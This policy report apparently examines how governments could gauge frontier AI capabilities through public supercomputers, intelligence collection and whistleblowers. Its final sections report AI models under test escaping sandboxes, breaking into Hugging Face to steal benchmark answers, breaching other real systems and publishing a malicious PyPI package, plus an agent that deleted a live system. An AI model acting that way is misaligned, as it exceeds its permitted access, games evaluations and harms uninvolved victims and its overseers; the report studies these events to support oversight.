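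NNSA can test open-weight models on its own classified machines without a company's help. Few other states could do the same, because few have nuclear weapons scientists. Britain and France do, and they already hold classified exchanges with NNSA on nuclear threats. A country without such scientists would have to rely on another government's judgment.

### An assessor that no developer pays

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that no qualified outsider is positioned to catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. Universities and nonprofit companies run these centers under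 government contracts, and most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are centers of this kind.

Liu names four candidates with experience in AI and cybersecurity: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centers at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the program through which the US government approves cloud services after an outside assessment.

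The main argument for these centers is that they don't depend on fees from the developers they would assess, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The auditors that developers are now hiring, by contrast, have a reason to keep their clients happy.

But the centers do depend on the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which already has contracts with all four candidates, so a center that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of an important customer. The proposal therefore protects better against a company's influence than against the NSA's. Congress could reduce the problem by having the centers report to its committees as well.

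Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem. CAISI could download the weights of GLM-5.2, yet it did not finish its assessment until 22 days after the model's release. Two assessments of that length, one after the other, would not fit into the 30 days of early access that the order allows, so the center would have to assess the model at the same time as the NSA.

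The proposal also doesn't give the government any new access to unreleased models.

### What a state could learn by training models

A laboratory that trains its own models can measure how ability grows with compute, which outsiders have to estimate from published methods. It could train a series of models with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and test each on hacking, biology and AI research. It could repeat the series with a new training method, or with text from a stronger model, to see how much compute each change saves. OpenAI did something similar before training GPT-4.

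Experiments of this kind need much less hardware than training a frontier model does. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois plans to install a computer called Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so Equinox would match about 25,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the leading models of 2024, in about six days.

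The laboratory would also have the weights, the training records and a version without filters, so its staff could study what the model is doing as well as how it scores. But they would be studying their own model. If a company had found a much better training method and kept it secret, a state relying on the laboratory's results would underestimate that company's models.

Switzerland has shown that a country without a leading developer can train a large model on a public supercomputer. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Assuming six operations per weight for each token, training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta used about as much compute to train the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which it released more than a year earlier.

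### The Genesis Mission and its machines

The largest public program in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to double scientific productivity within a decade by using AI (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Department of Energy leads it. By October 2026 it had 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Its national challenges include finding the causes of chronic disease, detecting biological threats early and designing weapons faster (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The priorities Burt describes do not include measuring what the AI companies can do.

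The mission's biggest machine will be Solstice, also at Argonne, with 100,000 Blackwell chips. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025) names Nvidia and Oracle as partners in both Solstice and Equinox. In an undated description, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility calls both systems "still in early stages of development". The commentator Glenn Lockwood says a third computer, Lux, will use about 10,000 AMD chips at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He calls Lux and Equinox "modest".

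Europe's public machines are of similar size to the two smaller American ones, or smaller still. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol and Germany's JUPITER in Jülich both opened in 2025, and Apertus came from Switzerland's Alps. The table compares the public machines with Colossus 2 and the Stargate site in Abilene:

| Machine or site | Host | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
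| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Mixed | 1,475,000 | 100% |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI's project | Mixed | 1,020,000 | 69% |
| Solstice (planned) | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia | About 250,000 | 17% |
| Equinox (planned) | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia | About 25,000 | 1.7% |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 10,000 AMD | About 25,000 | 1.7% |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia | About 24,000 | 1.6% |
| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | About 10,800 Nvidia | About 10,800 | 0.7% |
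| Isambard-AI | Bristol, Britain | 5,448 Nvidia | About 5,400 | 0.4% |

Every public machine in the table uses chips from an American company. A European state that owns one depends less on AI developers, but it depends on an American supplier and American export policy to replace or expand the machine.

Companies also supply models to the laboratories. In August 2025 NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's latest "o-series" reasoning models. Testers could safely ask a model secret questions on such a machine. But NNSA had installed the models for research, and OpenAI had released the newer GPT-5 to the public three weeks before the announcement. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, on an Nvidia platform, according to NNSA (2026).

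The department relies on industry deliberately. It has agreements with 24 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*. The article quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying that "the government is not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them.

### Could a state keep pace?

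Money is the most obvious obstacle. In its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy requests $1.97 billion for AI, up from $889 million the year before. $1.2 billion of this would go to a new office for AI and quantum computing, which would pay for several supercomputers and the Genesis Mission. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the office's entire budget would buy about 32 MW of computing capacity. Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion at the same rate. A rich country could afford that, but Congress would have to appropriate many times what the department requested.

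The larger sums announced for the mission do little to change this. Burt reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments, but these cover the whole program, not just computers. Lockwood notes that the mission started without additional funding, and thinks $293 million announced in March 2026 was not new money either. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told Zhang that reports of his office diverting research funds to it were wrong. Microsoft has promised $60 million, two-thirds of it in credits for its own cloud and AI services.

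Staff are also hard to hire. Federal pay is capped at about $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even typical AI specialists, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. A research center outside the civil service can pay more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one at the Commerce Department for this reason, with a role in developing ways to measure and evaluate AI models. The center would still compete with companies that offer shares as well as salaries. A few dozen good people may be enough to test frontier models but not to build one.

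Even with the staff, a laboratory would be well behind the frontier. Using every chip in Solstice to train one model for 90 days would provide about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 9 × 10²⁷ on Colossus 2. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every six to eight months, Solstice could match today's Colossus 2 run in about 15 to 20 months. This assumes the laboratory knows the best methods and the mission's scientists give up the machine for three months.

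Open-weight models are only about four to eight months behind the frontier, so a government would get a more current view by downloading one than by training its own. Training models itself is worth paying for mainly because it would show officials how capabilities depend on compute, which would help them judge a company's claims or a foreign data center.

### The risk of speeding up the race

A state program could also encourage the development it is supposed to watch. Congress has given the Department of Energy money to develop "state-of-the-art self-improving AI models" with private partners, and NNSA has asked industry for ideas about such models for physics and engineering. "Self-improving" could simply describe a model that gets better at physics as it receives experimental results, rather than runaway AI research. But staff who worked on these systems would still be developing an ability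 related to the one officials most need to watch for.

A foreign government might assume that a national laboratory testing AI was trying to build a weapon with it. The administration's 2025 AI plan described a race for global dominance, and the Energy Department now advertises its projects as advancing "Super Intelligence" for science. Satellite images of 100,000 chips at the laboratory would not show what the staff were using them for. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that bringing AI companies into the laboratories raises the stakes of theft and the risk of escalation if an attack occurs. The partnerships also give attackers more ways in, because sensitive data passes among organisations with uneven security.

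A national laboratory may have little effect on the race while private sites have several times the capacity of any public one, because a rival would already be reacting to the companies. The effect would grow if the state tried to match the companies' capacity. A laboratory meant only to understand the frontier could avoid most of this effect by keeping its training runs much smaller than the largest private ones and withholding useful new methods from companies. Those limits would be hard to apply to the Genesis Mission, because its purpose is to build capable systems and its partners include the companies.

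## What can intelligence collection and company insiders add?

Spies and insiders can provide evidence about models that outsiders can't examine because the developer hasn't released them. An engineer can describe such a model, and an intercepted email can contain its test scores. It is hard to tell how much American agencies learn this way. The warnings they published in 2026 contained little evidence that was clearly their own. Surveillance law lets them collect much more on Chinese developers than on American ones.

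### What each method can reveal

Open-source intelligence uses material that anyone can find, such as job advertisements, research papers, procurement records and users' posts. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about using it to detect AI systems operating outside human control. One priority it identifies is collecting users' published conversations with AI systems. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. These records show some of what released models do, but users can't publish conversations with a model that only the developer's staff can use.

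Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They cite a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was supposed to fix a routine bug but deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Customers can notice an outage like that, but the company holds the logs needed to explain it.

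The specialists were most confident in a method closer to signals intelligence, the interception of communications. An AI agent that depends on a frontier model has to contact the model's servers at each step, and a few cloud companies run those servers. An intelligence agency that watched this traffic might notice an AI agent where nobody expected one. It would probably miss an AI agent that ran inside the developer's own network or had its own copy of the weights.

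Researchers' messages could reveal an unreleased model's abilities, an alarming incident, or the reasons for keeping the model internal. But encryption protects many messages, and an analyst has to recognise the important ones. An agency that broke into the company's network could copy the test results, and if it also copied the model's weights, it could run its own tests.

Human sources include recruited spies, defectors and people who talk too freely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. That is few enough for an intelligence agency to notice when several well-known researchers change jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably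 working on a bomb. A stop in publishing is a weaker clue today because the leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret.

Tracking people also matters because much AI research needs little hardware. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at large scale takes many more chips, which are easier to detect.

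Financial records can show that a company is renting chips or hiring. Intelligence agencies already watch trade in nuclear equipment through informants, intercepted shipments and other methods, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). But AI chips have many uses, so a purchase alone doesn't show what the buyer is doing with them.

| Method | Whether a large AI project exists | What released models can do | What unreleased models can do | What a model is doing |
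|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sources | Job advertisements, announcements, permits | Published tests, users' reports | Rumors and leaks | Incidents that users or victims report |
| Intercepted communications | Plans and orders | Results the developer kept private | Test results, reasons for delaying release | Internal incident reports, unusual network traffic |
| Human sources | A secret project's purpose and location | Weaknesses the developer knows about | First-hand accounts | First-hand accounts |
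| Tracking of researchers, purchases and finance | Hiring, chip orders, rentals | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Payments for servers that nobody authorised |

Some arms control treaties make intelligence collection easier. From SALT I to New START, they allowed each side to use national technical means (its own remote collection, such as satellites and signals interception) and forbade interference with them. No such treaty covers AI, so developers and governments are free to hide what they can.

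### Both errors in Iraq

American intelligence underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated them in 2002. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha before the Gulf War and found no violation, even though Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at that site. American agencies knew that Iraq was interested in nuclear weapons, but they missed its largest enrichment effort, which used magnetic separators called calutrons. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few analysts expected another country to choose them. After the Gulf War, a defector described the program and inspectors found the equipment.

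An AI project could escape notice for similar reasons. It might use a method that the leading companies had given up, or occupy part of a data center that officials had already checked.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They based this partly on Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy doubted this, and the tubes turned out to be for ordinary rockets. Claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

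The first error contributed to the second. Analysts remembered how much Iraq had hidden before 1991, so they treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. An alarm about a secret AI project could rest on similar evidence, such as a large chip order with several possible uses and one frightened employee's account. Officials would need to ask what evidence they would expect if the alarm were false.

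### What the agencies published in 2026

Intelligence agencies may know much more than they publish, so the public record is only a rough guide to what they have collected.

In its annual threat assessment, released in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, a goal similar to one China announced in 2017. The section on AI names no model or company and gives no evidence for its judgments, so readers cannot tell whether any of them came from American developers. The assessment treats AI far more prominently than those of 2024 and 2025 (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026), but it would not help an official identify an emergency. It used information available up to March 14, when Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos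 Preview for 18 days, but nothing in the public text suggests that the agencies knew what the model could do.

A more urgent warning followed on June 22. The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both hacking and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They cited no tests, intercepted messages or other evidence, and most of the statement is practical advice, such as installing security updates faster.

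CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* interprets the Five Eyes warning as a forecast that abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak would soon be widely available. The agencies may have had secret evidence, but an outsider could have made the same forecast from what the companies had published. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview in April, and open-weight models had been only months behind closed ones. The forecast was about right, since by September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits by itself.

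In the same week, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had gained on the leading American models faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. The article refers to unnamed officials and doesn't say what the agencies had predicted. Its examples were all public. The Chinese example was GLM-5.2, which CAISI could download and test. The Japanese one was Fugu Ultra, Sakana AI's system that switches between publicly available models. The claim that Fugu Ultra matched Mythos came from Sakana itself.

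If the report is right, secret collection had not prepared the agencies for products about to be released. It would be less surprising if they also knew little about unreleased Chinese models. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios, without offering evidence, that Chinese developers quite possibly "have things privately that are really, really good."

### The distillation advisory

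The most detailed public accusation concerned distillation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). The US government claimed that Moonshot had used Fable 5's answers in Kimi K3.

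Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only about 18 days before Kimi K3's release, because Anthropic had suspended it for almost three weeks. That could be long enough to collect examples for the last stages of training, but dates and volumes would have made the accusation easier to judge.

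On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory lists which models each company used and describes how the companies hid behind resellers, called "transfer stations", and pools of shared subscriptions.

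SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred that the Chinese government was aware of the distillation campaigns but presented no direct evidence that it directed or coordinated them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice.

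Some of the details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period they gave ends too early. There is other evidence for the main accusation, but the mistake is a reason to check the lists before accepting them.

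Much of that other evidence came from American companies. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of such attacks. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and matched data from the requests to public profiles of its senior staff, according to Bouchard's *AI Distillation Explained*. Anthropic also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies' description of MiniMax includes the same switch.

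OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee that month accusing DeepSeek and others, according to Mahmood, who testified there in April. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface as early as 2024. OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) any details of its evidence against DeepSeek.

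The agencies added the names of three companies that Anthropic had not named in February, and a description of how StepFun organised accounts among its employees. Those details could have come from secret collection or from other American companies' records.

American developers can observe distillation best because they keep logs of requests to their models. In this case, the government's public evidence about foreign developers depended heavily on domestic ones. These companies also have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take China's rapid progress as proof that the controls don't work.

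Even if every accusation is correct, the advisory mainly explains how Chinese companies gained some of their abilities and gives little information about what their unreleased models can do.

### Spying abroad and at home

American agencies have wide powers to collect intelligence abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government obtain the communications of foreigners overseas without a separate court order for each person, according to *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), given to a Senate committee. A special court approves the program's procedures but does not choose its targets. The law lapsed in June 2026, but Just Security reported in July that the program was continuing under earlier court approvals. Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, allows still broader collection abroad, including in bulk. An engineer at DeepSeek could therefore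 be a lawful target if the agencies were seeking foreign intelligence.

An engineer at OpenAI has much stronger protection. Executive Order 12333 and the guidelines based on it govern what the agencies can collect, keep and share about "US persons", as Feldman (2026) describes in *The Collection Fallacy*. That term generally includes American companies. The order bars agencies such as the CIA and NSA from collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about US persons' domestic activities. It also forbids them to ask others to do what they may not do themselves, so the NSA couldn't ask its British counterpart to spy on OpenAI instead.

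To wiretap a US company as an intelligence target, the government generally has to convince a court that the company is probably an agent of a foreign power. An ordinary criminal warrant requires evidence of a crime, and building a dangerous model is not usually a crime. In the loss-of-control scenario, the company may not have broken any law before the takeover.

The agencies can still read public information, accept what a company offers, and sometimes see an American's messages to a foreign target. They can also buy personal data, including phone locations and browsing histories, from brokers without a warrant, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A bad few weeks for mass surveillance*. Location data might show that researchers had started working through the night, but not what their model could do.

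A foreign intelligence service doesn't have to follow these rules. In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that Chinese spies were likely to target frontier AI companies and that American counterintelligence had fallen behind, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). They did not show how much China had obtained. But if China stole the test results or weights of an unreleased American model, it could know more about that model than the US government does.

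Limits on domestic surveillance serve a good purpose, because a government that could read a company's messages whenever it suspected an AI emergency could use the same excuse to spy on its critics. A law requiring companies to disclose specific test results and incidents would give officials more useful evidence with less intrusion.

For a country without a leading developer, nearly all the important targets are foreign. Its law may allow it to spy on them, but spying on American companies could damage an alliance it depends on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that states with weak intelligence services could rely on intelligence shared by stronger ones. In nuclear arms control, however, such sharing is voluntary and inconsistent. A government that receives only the conclusions still has to take another state's word, as allies did when they accepted American claims about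 Iraq.

### The intelligence director's new role

On October 4 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director oversees the US intelligence agencies and receives what they learn about foreign developers. Clayton now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

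The other members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that it has focused on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

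This arrangement could help officials put scattered evidence together. Clayton can compare intelligence on China with the NSA's tests of American models. The FTC, unlike the spy agencies, can order companies to file reports even when it doesn't suspect a violation. The announcement gives Clayton no new authority to spy on American developers.

Clayton's two jobs could also conflict. Trump wants the task force to keep America in the lead, while the intelligence agencies are supposed to report threats independently of policy. A finding that an American model was dangerous would be awkward for the official coordinating that policy.

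### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can give the government information without the company's permission and without any agency having to spy. But employees who speak up might lose their jobs or face a lawsuit. Their legal protection depends on where they work and what they report.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union | US federal law, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Depends on the law; none is specific to AI |
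| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Mainly violations of existing laws, such as securities fraud |
| Where they can report it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people in the company | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office | The agency responsible, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

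California's law best fits an AI emergency because it can protect insiders who report a danger even if the company has broken no rule. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This includes incidents caused by a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

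But these provisions protect only a small group. A member of the safety team would probably qualify, while an engineer who ran the experiments and noticed the tenfold speed-up might not. General law protects other California employees who reasonably suspect illegal activity. Someone who reports a danger before they can call it specific and substantial takes a greater risk.

European law protects a wider group. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. Whistleblowers who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when officials fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The report must also concern a breach, and the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European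 employment rules would probably not protect that engineer from being fired.

US federal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. The SEC can pay them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee of an AI company might qualify by showing that the company had misled investors about safety, but not merely by showing that its model was dangerous. Federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but this too leaves out dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill much of that gap by covering reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

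Whistleblowers in foreign projects face worse dangers than losing their jobs. Scher suggests offering them and their families asylum. Governments could also pay whistleblowers, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that other countries might see this as paying their citizens to defect.

Governments cannot count on a whistleblower coming forward in time. Employees may share the company's goals, own its stock or assume that somebody else will speak up. An employee who does speak up may be wrong or understand only part of the project. Officials need to be able to check the claim within days, but for an unreleased model the records they need are usually inside the company.

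## Did outside evidence come first in two cases from 2026?

Outside evidence came first in only a small part of the two cases. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic knew about Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability before anyone else, and outsiders learned most of the rest through the company. In the second case, AI models broke into real systems during tests. One victim detected the attack on its own, and its report helped start the reviews that uncovered several other break-ins.

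### Who knew about Claude Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general sale. It gave selected organisations, mainly large technology companies, access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6, a clear advance in hacking | Anyone with an account |
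| February 24 | Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Probably before April 7 | UK AISI receives an early version to test | British officials |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and gives partners a stronger version | The partners directly, the public through Anthropic's account |
| April | UK AISI publishes its first results | The public |
| May 13 | UK AISI publishes results for a newer version | The public |
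| June 9 | Anthropic puts Fable 5 on sale | Customers, but with the hacking ability filtered out |
| June 11 | Epoch AI reviews the public evidence | The public |

American officials may have known as early as the British did, through CAISI's agreement with Anthropic.

The British tests gave the government evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims. UK AISI had run the same hacking tests on models since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, so it could compare the new model's results with those of earlier ones. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level problems. No model had solved any problems at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22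 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which had no active defenders. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so the test didn't show whether it could attack that equipment. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who let it run longer could have got further.

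UK AISI's first tests also seem to have used a weaker version than Anthropic's partners received. According to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), the institute reported in May that a newer checkpoint, or snapshot of the model, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says the version that finished Cooling Tower was the one partners had received on April 7.

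With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six is weak evidence. But Epoch AI also compared the two versions on other tests and found the early one about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the April one much better. Officials who relied on the first British results would therefore have underestimated a model that companies outside Anthropic were already using. This can happen without bad faith, because a developer keeps training a model while testers examine an earlier version.

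### What the public evidence added

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure whether a model can exploit a flaw, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Extrapolating the trend in March would have put Mythos Preview's level in about November.

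It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. An outsider could have collected these figures from public records without asking Anthropic. But Project Glasswing offered partners up to $100 million in credits, so they were also searching much harder. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort, 3.6 times the usual effort would explain May's figure without any improvement in the model.

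The maintainers of curl got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their software was already heavily audited, and other AI tools had searched it before. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were good at it too. The clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

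All this evidence was public, but much of it depended on Anthropic. The company had not put Mythos Preview on sale, so every test score came from Anthropic or from someone it had given access. Epoch AI could check whether the scores were consistent, and it cleared up a confusion between the two versions that had led some people to call the model overhyped. But Epoch AI could not have measured the jump if Anthropic had kept the model to itself.

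### Could an outsider have seen the jump coming?

Compute monitoring would at best have given a vague warning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model does not break the trend if you account for its larger size and the time that had passed. If that is right, someone watching data centers grow could have expected larger and more capable models in 2026, but would not have known which company would finish one first or that it would be so good at writing exploits. Even identifying the right data center would have been hard, because Anthropic rents most of its chips.

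Tests of open-weight models might have revealed that AI could find software flaws, but not that it could build complete exploits. Epoch AI reports a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has selected is easier than finding it in a whole program, but the claim suggests that part of the ability to find flaws was already freely available. Open-weight models could not build complete exploits until GLM-5.3, months after Anthropic's announcement.

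Trend lines gave a better warning, although they still underestimated the jump. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Over the five months to April, ability would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 at the slower rate and 2.1 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). An official who saw the estimate shorten that much in three months had good reason to prepare for further surprises, but could not have known when the next one would come.

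The best clue was probably Opus 4.6, a model on general sale. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, calls it a notable jump in hacking ability when it appeared in February. A government with an account and a simulation like The Last Ones could have found that the model got halfway through an attack on a company network. That would have justified urgent work on defenses, but Anthropic's staff started using the next model that same month.

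### Break-ins during tests

The second case began in mid-July, when Hugging Face, the site from which CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2, detected an intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack that an autonomous AI system ran from start to finish, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had told the police but did not know which model was responsible.

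Five days later, OpenAI identified the attackers as its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI says its security team also noticed the unusual activity but gives no date, so it is unclear who noticed first.

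One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a government could not have tested it by buying OpenAI's products. Outsiders saw what the prototype could do only because it attacked one of them, and even then they needed OpenAI to tell them whose model it was.

Hugging Face's investigation also showed a practical use for open-weight models. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. A government agency investigating a similar attack might face the same refusals. Even if it didn't, depending on a suspect's product would be unwise.

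OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. They told the victims and Irregular, the security company that had built the test environments, on July 27 and published their findings on July 30. The earliest incidents dated from April. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open.

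The two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. In another part of the same case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry of code that programmers install, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automatic security did remove the package after about an hour, but nobody there knew that an AI model under test had made it.

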